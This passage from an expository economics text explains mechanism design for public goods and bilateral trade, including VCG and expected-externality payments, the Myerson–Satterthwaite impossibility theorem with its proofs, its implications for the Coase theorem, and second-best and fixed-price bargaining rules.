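The charges must add up to 10 when both values are +5 and to 0 when both are −2, for a total of 10. They must add up to 3 in each of the two mixed cases, for a total of 6. But both totals are sums of the same four charges, *h*₁(5), *h*₂(5), *h*₁(−2) and *h*₂(−2), so they would have to be equal. Therefore, no charges can balance the budget in all four cases.

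Economists usually credit Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont with the general result that no rule can be strategy-proof, utilitarian and budget-balanced for all preferences. But d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet point out in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979) that the budget can balance when utilities take a particular quadratic form. Suppose three neighbours are choosing the size of a playground, and the largest possible total utility is a quadratic expression in their types. Each term then involves at most two neighbours, so the charge to a neighbour whose type is not in it can absorb the term without affecting anyone's incentives.

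### Living with the imbalance

The group can keep the money by letting two neighbours decide by Clarke's rule and give their payments to the third. This is strategy-proof and balances the budget, but it ignores the third neighbour's preferences. If the neighbours draw lots for the roles, each expects 0.708, which is more than the 0.594 from applying Clarke's rule to all three but less than under majority rule.

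A government can do something similar on a larger scale by asking only a sample of its citizens. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, calculated the best sample size for Groves's scheme, treating all the payments as lost. A larger sample makes a wrong decision less likely, but the payments grow with the square of its size. They found that the best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of the population. In their simulation, when the government's best guess of the project's average value was zero, the best sample was about 240 people out of a million and 1,300 out of a hundred million. The calculation is pessimistic because the payments only redistribute income if the government can recover the subsidies through lump-sum taxes.

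Other researchers have tried to reduce the payments without leaving anybody out. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013) look for Groves mechanisms that take as little money as possible from participants while needing no outside funds. They have in mind problems such as assigning take-off slots to airlines, where there is no seller to receive the money.

### Two people can cheat together

Strategy-proofness ensures only that no one can gain by lying alone. Suppose the two opponents of the playground agree to report −6 each instead of −2. The total is then −7, so the neighbours leave the lot empty. If either opponent's report were removed, the other two would add up to 5 − 6 = −1, and the lot would still be empty. Neither opponent has changed the decision alone, so neither pays anything, and each avoids a loss of 2.

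If only one of them had exaggerated, she would have paid 3 to avoid a loss of 2. Because both exaggerated, neither pays the charge. Their agreement is also fairly stable, because neither gains by reporting truthfully while the other keeps exaggerating.

Green and Laffont noted that any two people who favour a project can do the same by both announcing very large values. They also saw that the reward for honesty shrinks as the population grows. A person's report affects their payoff only if it changes the decision, which almost never happens in a city of a million people. The incentive to be honest remains, but it may be too weak to make anyone think hard about their answer. Quadratic voting, a later proposal, also makes people pay for influence, charging them the square of the number of votes they cast.

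### Paying for the expected effect

The budget problem arises because a neighbour's VCG payment depends on all three reports, so whoever receives the money can influence the amount by changing her own report. In 1979, Kenneth Arrow and, independently, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet avoided this problem by weakening the requirement from strategy-proofness to incentive compatibility. Honesty then needs to be best only on average, so a payment can depend on the average effect of a report instead of its actual effect. Pratt and Zeckhauser, in *Incentive-based Decentralization*, call these expected-externality payments, where an externality is an effect on other people.

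For each person *i*, let *X*ᵢ be the total value of the decision to build for everyone else, and define

*g*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ) = E[*X*ᵢ × *d*(*r*ᵢ, *X*ᵢ)].

This is what the others can expect to get from the decision if person *i* reports *r*ᵢ and they report honestly. In a group of *n* people, person *i* receives

*t*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ) − [1/(*n* − 1)] × Σ *g*ⱼ(*r*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over everyone except *i*. Each person receives her own *g*, and the others pay for it in equal shares. The payments therefore sum to zero whatever people report.

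They also keep people honest. What a neighbour contributes to the other two depends only on their reports, so she can ignore it when choosing her own. The rest of her expected utility is

E[*v* × *d*(*r*, *X*)] + E[*X* × *d*(*r*, *X*)] = E[(*v* + *X*) × *d*(*r*, *X*)].

Honest reporting maximises this, because the neighbours then build exactly when *v* + *X* is positive. The argument is the same as for VCG, except with an average over *X*.

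In the neighbours' case, *g* is 2.125 for a report of +2 or −2, but only 1.5 for +5 or −5, because a strong report sometimes overrides what the other two want. With values +5, −2 and −2, the supporter pays 0.625 and the two opponents split that amount equally. The table shows what a neighbour can expect once she knows her own value, if everyone reports honestly.

| Own value | Majority rule | Clarke's VCG mechanism | Expected-externality mechanism |
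|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.75 |
| +2 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| −2 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.44 |
| −5 | −1.25 | −1.56 | −1.25 |
| Average | 0.875 | 0.594 | 0.906 |

The expected-externality mechanism achieves the same 0.906 as the utilitarian rule. In this example it is at least as good as majority rule for every type, so neighbours who already vote could switch to it without anybody expecting to lose. Clarke's mechanism is worse than majority rule for every type.

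The mechanism, however, depends on what people believe. Its payments are calculated from the probability of each type, so someone has to know those probabilities and everyone has to agree with them. The proof also assumes that types are independent, which d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call very restrictive. For a finite number of types, they proved that a weaker condition on beliefs is enough, but they left open whether that condition is necessary.

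### Someone expects to lose

The same mechanism can help a buyer and a seller trade. In Myerson's example, the good is worth 0 or 80 dollars to the seller and 20 or 100 dollars to the buyer. Suppose the starting price is 50 dollars. At that price, a weak trader (a seller at 0 or a buyer at 100) gains 50 dollars from trading, and a strong one (a seller at 80 or a buyer at 20) loses 30. As before, they should trade unless both are strong.

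If a trader reports that he is weak, they trade for certain, and the other side's expected gain is ½ × 50 − ½ × 30 = 10 dollars. If he reports that he is strong, they trade only if the other is weak, and the other side's expected gain is ½ × 50 = 25 dollars. With two people, each trader receives the figure for his own report and pays the figure for the other's. If both are weak, these payments cancel and the price stays at 50 dollars. If one is weak and the other strong, the strong trader receives an extra 25 − 10 = 15 dollars, so the price is 65 dollars if the seller is strong and 35 if the buyer is.

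| True type | Expected gain from honesty | Expected gain from lying |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | ½ × 50 + ½ × 35 = 42.5 | ½ × 65 + ½ × 0 = 32.5 |
| Strong | ½ × (−15) + ½ × 0 = −7.5 | ½ × (−30) + ½ × (−45) = −37.5 |

Honesty is best for both types, the budget balances, and the average joint gain is 35 dollars, the most possible. But the plan is not strategy-proof, because a weak trader who knew the other was also weak would get 65 dollars by lying but only 50 by being honest. He would lie whenever he thought the probability that the other was weak was above 70 per cent.

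A strong trader, meanwhile, expects to lose 7.5 dollars. He would rather not take part, and if others know that strong traders stay out, the mechanism no longer makes all the worthwhile trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite identified this as the weakness of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's solution.

The weakness may not matter if a government can make people take part, but a buyer and a seller can usually refuse to trade. Baliga and Maskin (2003), in *Mechanism Design for the Environment*, argue that compulsory participation is necessary for efficiency when nobody can be excluded from the effects, as with pollution.

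To break even, a strong trader needs an extra 30 dollars from a weak partner instead of 15. But a weak trader would then expect 40 dollars from pretending to be strong and only 35 from being honest. He stays honest only if the extra payment is at most 25 dollars. Myerson's plan pays the 30 dollars and keeps weak traders honest by canceling some trades between weak and strong traders.

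## Why can no bargaining rule always let a buyer and a seller trade when they should?

Myerson's plan for the seller at 0 or 80 dollars and the buyer at 20 or 100 gives up some worthwhile trades, and the traders cannot avoid this. Making every worthwhile trade would bring the two a combined average of 35 dollars. But a weak trader would then be honest only if he expected at least 40 dollars more than a strong one, who must expect at least 0. Each trader is weak half the time, so the traders would have to receive an average of at least 20 dollars each, or 40 in total. An outsider would have to contribute the missing 5 dollars.

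Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that the same kind of shortfall arises whenever a buyer and a seller have a continuous range of possible values and do not know in advance whether they should trade.

### The theorem

A seller owns one indivisible object, worth *v*₁ to him and *v*₂ to the only possible buyer. Each knows only their own value. The seller's value lies between *a*₁ and *b*₁ and the buyer's between *a*₂ and *b*₂. The values are independent, and each has a continuous probability density that is positive throughout its interval. Both traders are risk neutral and have quasilinear utility. Trade is efficient if the object changes hands whenever *v*₂ is greater than *v*₁ and never when it is smaller.

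If the intervals of possible values for the buyer and the seller overlap at more than a single point, no incentive-compatible mechanism that every type would willingly join can guarantee efficient trade without an outside subsidy.

By the revelation principle, the theorem covers every equilibrium of every bargaining procedure, including sealed bids, arbitration and any number of rounds of haggling. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) extends it to a class of behavioural models that do not require rational expectations.

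### Why honesty fixes the gains

Consider the buyer. Let *p*₂(*w*) be the probability that she gets the object if she reports *w* and the seller is honest, and let *U*₂(*w*) be the expected gain of an honest buyer whose value is *w*. A buyer with a higher value *v* could also report *w*. She would get the object as often as an honest buyer at *w* and pay the same, but each time she got it, it would be worth *v* − *w* more to her. Honesty therefore requires

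*U*₂(*v*) ≥ *U*₂(*w*) + (*v* − *w*) × *p*₂(*w*).

A buyer at *w* must not want to report *v* either, which limits the difference from above. Together, the two conditions give

(*v* − *w*) × *p*₂(*w*) ≤ *U*₂(*v*) − *U*₂(*w*) ≤ (*v* − *w*) × *p*₂(*v*).

Suppose the seller's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and trade is efficient. A buyer at 0.5 then gets the object with probability 0.5, and a buyer at 0.6 gets it with probability 0.6. The second buyer must expect between 0.05 and 0.06 more than the first. As the distance between the two values shrinks, the bounds close in on each other, so *U*₂ rises at the rate *p*₂. Adding up these small increases gives the envelope formula,

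*U*₂(*v*) = *U*₂(*a*₂) + ∫ *p*₂(*t*) d*t*, with *t* running from *a*₂ to *v*.

The seller's formula is the mirror image, because he gains most when his value is low. If *p*₁(*t*) is the probability that a seller at *t* sells, then

*U*₁(*v*) = *U*₁(*b*₁) + ∫ *p*₁(*t*) d*t*, with *t* running from *v* to *b*₁.

Payments do not appear in either formula. If two incentive-compatible mechanisms make the same decisions, each trader's expected gains in the two can differ only by an amount that is the same for all of that trader's types. Economists call this payoff equivalence. A new pricing scheme therefore cannot change how much more one type gains than another unless it also changes the decisions. Krishna and Perry (1998), in *Efficient Mechanism Design*, proved payoff equivalence for people who have a separate private value for each of several alternatives, without assuming that the mechanism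 is smooth.

### Why the gains run out

Let *F*₁(*t*) and *F*₂(*t*) be the probabilities that the seller's and the buyer's values are below *t*. If trade is efficient, a buyer with value *t* gets the object whenever the seller's value is below *t*, so the buyer's probability of trading is *p*₂(*t*) = *F*₁(*t*). A seller with value *t* sells whenever the buyer's value is above *t*, so the seller's probability of trading is *p*₁(*t*) = 1 − *F*₂(*t*).

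We can now work out how much honesty costs on average. Suppose first that both values range over the same interval. By the envelope formula, every buyer with a value above *t* collects the increase at *t*, which is *F*₁(*t*), and the buyer's value is above *t* with probability 1 − *F*₂(*t*). On average, then, the buyer must get

*I* = ∫ (1 − *F*₂(*t*)) × *F*₁(*t*) d*t*

more than the lowest type of buyer. Every seller with a value below *t* collects 1 − *F*₂(*t*), and the seller's value is below *t* with probability *F*₁(*t*). So the seller must also get an average of *I* more than his worst-off type.

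The expected gain from efficient trade is also *I*. When the traders trade, they gain the difference between their values, *v*₂ − *v*₁. A point *t* lies between their values if the seller's value is below it and the buyer's is above it, which happens with probability *F*₁(*t*) × (1 − *F*₂(*t*)). Adding up this probability over all points gives the expected gain, *I*.

Trade therefore creates an expected gain of *I*, but getting both traders to report their values honestly requires giving them 2*I*. The worst-off types, the buyer with the lowest value and the seller with the highest, have to make up the difference, so their expected gains must add up to −*I*. At least one of them expects a loss and refuses to take part.

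If the intervals overlap only partly, the calculation is the same except that the shortfall comes from the overlap alone:

*U*₁(*b*₁) + *U*₂(*a*₂) = −∫ (1 − *F*₂(*t*)) × *F*₁(*t*) d*t*, with *t* running from *a*₂ to *b*₁.

Since both densities are positive, the integral is positive whenever the traders' ranges of possible values overlap. The integral is also the smallest subsidy from an outsider that would make efficient and voluntary trade possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the outsider cannot reduce the expected cost by making the subsidy depend on the traders' reports.

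When both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the subsidy is

∫ (1 − *t*) × *t* d*t* = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

The expected gain from trade is 1/6, because the buyer has the higher value half the time, and the average difference is then 1/3. A buyer with value *v* must expect a gain of at least *v*²/2, which is 0.125 when *v* is 0.5 and 0.5 when *v* is 1. A seller with value *v* must expect at least (1 − *v*)²/2. Each trader therefore needs 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3, twice what trade produces, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

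The uniform case also gives a simple test for any bargaining game that people can refuse to play. Among the trades that take place, the buyer's value must exceed the seller's by at least 1/2 on average. Trading whenever the buyer's value is higher fails this test because the average difference is 1/3.

### A proof from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves deficit

Another proof of the theorem starts from a VCG mechanism. Suppose both values range from 0 to 1. If the buyer reports the higher value, she gets the object and pays the seller's reported value, while the seller receives the buyer's reported value. As in any VCG mechanism, each trader does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other reports.

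If the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.7, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.7. Each gains 0.4, which is the entire gain from trade, so an outsider has to contribute 0.4. *When Walras meets Vickrey* (2022) shows that the deficit equals the buyer's value minus the seller's for any pair who should trade and whose values come from the same interval. In the uniform case, the deficit averages 1/6 across all pairs, including those who should not trade.

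If traders are free to refuse, no efficient mechanism can run a smaller expected deficit than VCG. By payoff equivalence, each trader's expected gains under another efficient mechanism can differ from those under VCG only by a constant. Shrinking the deficit would mean subtracting from at least one trader's gains. But a buyer who values the good at 0 and a seller who values it at 1 already expect to gain nothing under VCG, so either would refuse to take part if anything were subtracted.

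Krishna and Perry turned this argument into a general test for any number of people. They set the fixed charges in the VCG mechanism so that each person's most reluctant type just breaks even. An efficient and voluntary mechanism can balance its budget exactly when this VCG mechanism does not lose money on average. They build such a mechanism by adding fixed transfers between people to the expected-externality mechanism, so that every type is willing to take part.

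### When trade is nearly certain

The table shows whether the problem fades as trade becomes more likely. The seller's value stays uniform between 0 and 1, while the buyer's uniform range moves upwards.

| Buyer's range | Chance that trade is worthwhile | Expected gain from efficient trade | Smallest subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.25 to 1.25 | 0.72 | 0.320 | 0.258 |
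| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.521 | 0.271 |
| 0.75 to 1.75 | 0.97 | 0.753 | 0.190 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0 |

As trade becomes more likely to be worthwhile, the subsidy needed to guarantee every worthwhile trade at first grows, because traders who expect to trade anyway have more to gain from bluffing about the price. Even when trade is worthwhile 97 per cent of the time, the subsidy would be about a quarter of the gains from trade.

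The problem disappears when the ranges no longer overlap. If the buyer's value is always at least 1 and the seller's is never more than 1, they can always trade at a price of 1. But the price then cannot depend on what the traders report. Since they always trade, a report could affect only the price, so every seller would send whichever report brought the highest price on average. Van Damme and Lang (2022) study such cases more generally in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*. When both sides know that an agreement is better than none, and one side can transfer utility to the other at a constant rate, the outcome of an efficient mechanism cannot depend on what each side privately knows it would get without an agreement. A seller who values the good highly therefore gets no higher a price than one who values it little.

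### Gaps between the possible values

The theorem can also fail if the traders have only a few possible values. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the object is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer, each with probability 1/2. They should trade only when it is worth 1 to the seller and 3 to the buyer. The rule "trade at a price of 2 if both are willing" achieves this, and neither trader expects a loss.

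In this example, a buyer who values the object at 3 but claims to value it at 0 never gets it, so she needs no reward for telling the truth. Neither does a seller who values it at 1. But in Myerson's example with 80 and 100 dollars, a trader who claims to be strong still trades half the time.

Gaps between possible values can also help when a person would gain by imitating someone with a different value. Krishna and Perry consider a bidder whose value lies either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, competing against one whose value is uniform between 0 and 3. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. The auctioneer can charge the first bidder an extra 1/6 for any bid of 2 or more, whether or not she wins, and she will still bid honestly. At a value of 2, she expects to gain 2/3 from the auction, or 1/2 after the fee, the same as she would get by bidding 1. The envelope formula doesn't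 hold across the gap because it relies on a chain of comparisons between nearby values, and there are no possible values between 1 and 2.

Suppose we restore the chain by letting the seller at 1 or 4 and the buyer at 0 or 3 also, very rarely, have any value in between. Between 1 and 3, *F*₁ and 1 − *F*₂ are both still about 1/2, so the smallest subsidy rises from 0 to about 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, the entire expected gain from trade. Yet a fixed price of 2 is still almost efficient, because it misses a worthwhile trade only when one of the rare types turns up. The subsidy the theorem requires for exact efficiency can therefore be a very poor guide to how much the traders lose without one. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best attainable rule always secures at least half of the first-best gains.

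Othman and Sandholm (2009), in *How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?*, used a computer to estimate how common the exceptions are. They began with a buyer whose value is 1 or 3 and a seller whose value is 0 or 2, and drew 30,000 random pairs of probabilities for these values. Efficient trade was possible in about 85 per cent of cases. It failed when the buyer was likely to have the high value and the seller the low one, because the cost of honesty, counted as before, then exceeds the gains from trade. If *x* is the probability that the buyer's value is 3 and *y* the probability that the seller's is 0, honesty costs 4*xy*, while efficient trade creates *x* + *y* + *xy*. The gains cover the cost if *x* and *y* are both 1/2, but not if both are 0.9.

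They then gave each trader more possible values, evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and tested 5,000 cases for each way of generating the probabilities. One was to draw them at random. The others used bell curves whose centres were independent, identical or opposite (one as far above the middle as the other was below it). The table gives the percentage of cases in which efficient trade was possible.

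| Possible values per trader | Random probabilities | Independent curves | Identical curves | Opposite curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 100 | 97.3 |
| 5 | 25.5 | 70.2 | 100 | 56.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 31.7 | 14.1 | 33.7 |

With ten values, the theorem's conclusion holds in most cases even though its assumptions do not. Othman and Sandholm found that in many of the exceptions the traders had little prospect of a worthwhile trade anyway, which makes the exceptions less encouraging.

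They describe the subsidies that would restore efficiency as relatively small. With twenty evenly weighted values, the average subsidy is 0.119. That is small compared with the price of the object but large compared with the gain it would buy, since the whole expected gain from trade in the continuous uniform case is only 0.167.

### When money matters more to some than to others

Quasilinear utility may be a reasonable approximation for someone buying a bicycle, but it is less plausible for a house, because richer people will usually pay more for one. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, showed that efficient trade can be possible when willingness to pay depends on wealth in this way.

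In the simplest example, a person with *m* in money gets utility *m* without the object and (1 + *θ*) × *m* with it, where *θ* is a private type between 0 and 1. Suppose the seller starts with the object and 40 in money, and the buyer starts with 60. They hold a lottery in which the winner takes the object and all 100 in money, and the seller wins with probability 40/100. A seller of type *θ* expects utility 0.4 × (1 + *θ*) × 100 = (1 + *θ*) × 40, the same as before. The buyer expects (1 + *θ*) × 60, which is more than the 60 she had before unless her *θ* is 0.

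Nobody has to report anything, so nobody can lie. The result is also Pareto efficient, because the object multiplies the value of money and the two therefore get the most out of it by giving it to whoever holds all the money. But either of them may win, whatever their types, so efficiency here no longer means that the object goes to the person with the higher type.

Lotteries also help in less extreme cases. Suppose the two have the same tastes and start equally well off, with the seller holding the object and the buyer holding more money. The buyer would then pay more for a small chance of getting the object than the seller would need to be paid for giving up that chance. This gain does not exist with quasilinear utility. In their main theorem, Garratt and Pycia assume that both people are risk averse and willing to pay more for the object as they get richer. They prove that, under some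 further conditions, efficient trade is possible for all but one initial division of the money, provided that utilities do not depend too strongly on private types. In the 2023 version, they add that it is also possible if risk aversion or the effect of wealth is strong enough.

These results show that the impossibility depends on quasilinear utility, but they do not yet offer a practical remedy. Few people would stake a house and their savings on a lottery. In one of the 2015 version's worked examples, which uses logarithmic utility of money, the seller starts with less than one part in 10²² of the traders' combined money. As utility gets closer to quasilinear, the scope for efficient trade shrinks, so the original theorem remains a good guide for objects that are cheap relative to people's wealth.

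The assumption that the two traders' values are independent also matters, because when the values are correlated, a designer can sometimes check one trader's report against the other's.

### What the theorem means for Coase

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining is costless, people will reach efficient agreements whoever holds the property rights at the start. For example, a steel mill whose smoke dirties a laundry's washing would stop polluting if clean air is worth more to the laundry than polluting is to the mill. If the mill has the right to pollute, the laundry would pay it to stop. Many economists concluded that governments need only define property rights clearly and leave the rest to negotiation.

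Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders have clear property rights and can bargain for as long as they like at no cost, yet they still miss worthwhile trades. *Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games* (2015) proves a similar impossibility for situations in which one party's choice affects the other. The standard example is the mill and the laundry.

Defenders of Coase can reply that his argument never covered cases with private information. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) lists perfect information among the assumptions behind the formal version, so each side knows the other's utility. The mill can then ask for almost everything clean air is worth to the laundry, and the laundry cannot bluff. On this view, private information is one more transaction cost. The reply saves the theorem but makes it much less useful, because negotiators seldom know what a deal is worth to the other side.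 In *Information and the Coase Theorem*, Farrell (1987) divides economists into those who draw large conclusions about government intervention from the theorem and those who consider it a mere tautology. The second group has the better case if the assumption of no transaction costs must also rule out private information.

A government would not necessarily do better. Officials do not know the parties' values either, so the same theorem applies to them if participation must be voluntary and the budget must balance. But they can compel people to take part, or they can subsidize the trade. Anyone who favors intervention therefore has to justify compulsion or public spending, which is harder than pointing out that private bargaining is imperfect.

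Private information also undermines Coase's claim that the initial owner doesn't affect the outcome. In *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, Segal and Whinston (2016) asked which initial owner would minimise the subsidy needed for efficient bargaining. When two people's values range over the same interval, the subsidy needed equals the expected gain from bargaining, so it is smallest when the object starts with whoever is likely to value it more.

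Suppose one person's value is uniform between 0 and 1, with an average of 1/2, and the other's tends to be higher, with a density of 2*v* and an average of 2/3. The higher of the two values averages 3/4. If the first person is the owner, the subsidy is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. If the second is, it falls to 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12. (Splitting the ownership between them can sometimes remove the need for a subsidy altogether.)

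The law can also let one person take the object without the other's consent in return for a fixed payment, just as a court may let a factory pollute if it pays damages. Segal and Whinston found that this payment should equal the other person's average value. If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the payment is 1/2. If the first person takes the object whenever it is worth more than 1/2 to him, its average value to whoever ends up with it is 5/8, even without bargaining. The best possible average is 2/3, so the subsidy still needed to reach it is 1/24, compared with 1/6 under ordinary ownership.

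Laboratory evidence supports the theorem over Coase's prediction. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *An experimental study of the effect of private information in the Coase theorem*, had pairs of people bargain with and without knowledge of each other's payoffs. Private information led to significantly more inefficiency and made the outcome depend more on the starting point. Bargaining also broke down many times, although costless negotiation and clear property rights should prevent this.

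The theorem has practical consequences for governments that sell public assets. Krishna and Perry point out that governments can't rely on resale to correct a bad initial allocation, because resales usually involve only a few parties with private information. A company that values a radio licence more than its first holder does may therefore fail to buy it later. When the United States sold its radio spectrum, Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to aim for efficient use, and the designers of the auction tried from the start to give the licences to the companies that valued them most.

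## What is the best that a buyer and a seller can do, and do they do it?

If a buyer and a seller cannot make every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, they have to give some up. They lose least by giving up trades that create little gain but require large payments to keep both sides honest. Myerson and Satterthwaite turned this idea into an exact rule, which economists can compare with how people bargain.

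### Which trades to give up

By the envelope formula, if buyers with value *t* trade a little more often, every buyer with a higher value must gain more. A buyer's value exceeds *t* with probability 1 − *F*₂(*t*), and the density *f*₂(*t*) measures how likely values close to *t* are. For each trade with a buyer at *t*, the mechanism must therefore leave an extra (1 − *F*₂(*t*))/*f*₂(*t*), on average, to buyers with higher values.

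Subtracting this amount from the buyer's value gives her virtual value,

*w*₂ = *v*₂ − (1 − *F*₂(*v*₂))/*f*₂(*v*₂).

A virtual value is a person's value corrected for the advantage that private information gives. For the seller the correction is upwards, because each trade with a seller at *v*₁ means leaving more to sellers with lower values:

*w*₁ = *v*₁ + *F*₁(*v*₁)/*f*₁(*v*₁).

Let *p* be the probability that the two trade, which can depend on both values. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that in any incentive-compatible mechanism, the expected gains of the worst-off types add up to the average difference in virtual values among the trades:

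*U*₁(*b*₁) + *U*₂(*a*₂) = E[(*w*₂ − *w*₁) × *p*].

If nobody expects a loss, the right-hand side must be at least 0. A trading rule has to satisfy only this participation inequality and one other condition, that buyers trade at least as often when their value is higher and sellers at least as often when theirs is lower. Suitable payments then make the rule incentive compatible, voluntary and budget-balanced.

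The second-best rule maximises the expected gain from trade, E[(*v*₂ − *v*₁) × *p*], subject to this inequality. Lagrange's method puts a price λ on the inequality and maximises

E[(*v*₂ − *v*₁) × *p*] + λ × E[(*w*₂ − *w*₁) × *p*].

We can now choose *p* separately for each pair of values. They should trade when (*v*₂ − *v*₁) + λ(*w*₂ − *w*₁) is positive. Dividing by 1 + λ and writing α = λ/(1 + λ), this becomes

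*v*₂ − α(1 − *F*₂(*v*₂))/*f*₂(*v*₂) > *v*₁ + α*F*₁(*v*₁)/*f*₁(*v*₁).

So the two trade when the buyer's partly corrected value exceeds the seller's. With α = 0 this is efficient trade, which violates the inequality. With α = 1 it is the rule that would maximize the profit of a broker who handled all trade. The traders want the smallest α that satisfies the inequality, which lies between 0 and 1. This derivation works if virtual values rise with actual values, as they do for many common distributions. Otherwise a designer must also make some neighbouring types trade equally often.

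### Two uniform values

When both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the buyer's virtual value is 2*v*₂ − 1 and the seller's is 2*v*₁. The condition for trade simplifies to

*v*₂ − *v*₁ > α/(1 + α),

so the traders need only a minimum gap *g* between their values. To find it, recall that the gap must average at least 1/2 among the trades that take place. If they trade whenever the gap is at least *g*, it averages *g* + (1 − *g*)/3, which equals 1/2 when *g* = 1/4. The correction weight α is therefore 1/3.

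A gap of size *d* has density 1 − *d*, so the expected gain is

∫ *d* × (1 − *d*) d*d* = 9/64, with *d* running from 1/4 to 1.

The traders' expected total gain is about 0.141, or 84 per cent of the 1/6 they would get from efficient trade. They miss seven of every sixteen worthwhile trades, but the missed trades would have produced only small gains.

The multiplier λ is 1/2, so the first dollar of an outside subsidy would add 50 cents to the gains from trade, and later dollars would add less. The full subsidy of 1/6 would raise the gains by only 0.026, or about 16 cents per dollar, and the traders would keep the rest.

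### Splitting the difference

In the uniform case, a simple game that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed in 1983 achieves the second-best rule. The buyer and the seller each write down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise they do not trade.

Both have a reason to bluff. Suppose the seller asks for (2/3)*v*₁ + 1/4, so that his price is uniform between 1/4 and 11/12. A buyer who bids *b* in this range trades with probability (3/2)(*b* − 1/4) and pays (3/4)*b* + 1/16 on average when she does. Her expected gain is

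(3/2)(*b* − 1/4) × (*v*₂ − (3/4)*b* − 1/16),

which is largest at *b* = (2/3)*v*₂ + 1/12. If she bids this way, the same calculation for the seller leads back to the price we started with, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. A buyer at 0.9 bids 0.68, a seller at 0.3 asks for 0.45, and they trade at about 0.57. But a buyer at 0.6 bids 0.48 and a seller at 0.45 asks for 0.55, so they miss a trade worth 0.15.

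The buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's exactly when *v*₂ − *v*₁ is at least 1/4, so they trade in the same cases as under the second-best rule. Myerson and Satterthwaite concluded that, in the uniform case, no equilibrium of any bargaining game that people can refuse to play gives a larger expected total than this.

The game also has much worse equilibria, and nothing in its rules leads people to the best one. If the seller always asks for 1 and the buyer always bids 0, neither can gain by changing strategy, and they never trade. The traders can also settle on a single price *r*, which each names when it is acceptable, and otherwise name a price that rules out trade. The expected total gain from trade is then *r*(1 − *r*)/2, which is 1/8 when *r* is 1/2 but only 0.045 when *r* is 0.9.

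The table compares several ways to trade in the uniform case.

| Rule | When they trade | Expected gain | Share of first-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade, with a subsidy | Buyer's value is higher | 0.167 | 100% |
| Second-best rule | Gap of at least 1/4 | 0.141 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Seller below 1/2, buyer above | 0.125 | 75% |
| Seller makes a final offer | Buyer's value is at least (1 + *v*₁)/2 | 0.125 | 75% |
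| Profit-maximising broker | Gap of at least 1/2 | 0.083 | 50% |

A fixed price does nine percentage points worse than the second-best rule, but it is strategy-proof, so neither trader has to guess how the other will bluff.

### Guarantees for other distributions

Fixed prices could do unusually well in the uniform case, but McAfee (2007) proved a general guarantee in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*. At a fixed price *r*, the traders secure at least a share *q* of the first-best gains, where *q* is the probability that the seller would accept *r* or the probability that the buyer would, whichever is smaller. If the buyer's median value is above the seller's, *q* is at least 1/2 at any price between the two medians, so the traders secure at least half of the first-best gains.

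The proof splits the gain from each trade into the buyer's part, *v*₂ − *r*, and the seller's part, *r* − *v*₁. Averaging over all trades gives

*F*₁(*r*) × ∫ (1 − *F*₂(*t*)) d*t* + (1 − *F*₂(*r*)) × ∫ *F*₁(*t*) d*t*,

where the first integral covers values above *r* and the second covers values below it. Replacing the factors in front of the integrals with *q* can only lower the total. The first-best gain is the integral of (1 − *F*₂(*t*)) × *F*₁(*t*) over all values, and dropping one of these two factors can only raise it. So the two integrals together are at least as large as the first-best gain, and the fixed price secures at least *q* times that gain.

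McAfee also analysed exponential distributions. If the two traders' values have the same exponential distribution, the best fixed price secures about 73 per cent of the first-best gains, or 86 per cent of the most that any incentive-compatible rule could secure. The share of gains lost to private information grows as the seller's value tends to be higher, which also leaves less to gain from trade.

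Without McAfee's condition on the medians, fixed prices can fail almost completely. Suppose that for any *t* between 0 and 20, the seller's value is at most *t* with probability e^(*t* − 20), and the buyer's is at least *t* with probability e^(−*t*). The seller usually values the object at nearly 20 and the buyer at nearly 0, so they should seldom trade. When they should, a price acceptable to both could lie anywhere between 0 and 20. No fixed price secures more than a tenth of the first-best gains. If the seller names the price, he can adapt it to his own value, usually by asking for 1 more than the object is worth to him. This secures about 73 per cent of the first-best gains.

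Deng, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade*, used final offers of this kind to show that incentive-compatible trade can always secure some fixed share of the first-best gains, which had long been an open question. They proved that the better of two rules, letting the seller name the price or letting the buyer name it, always secures at least a tenth of those gains.

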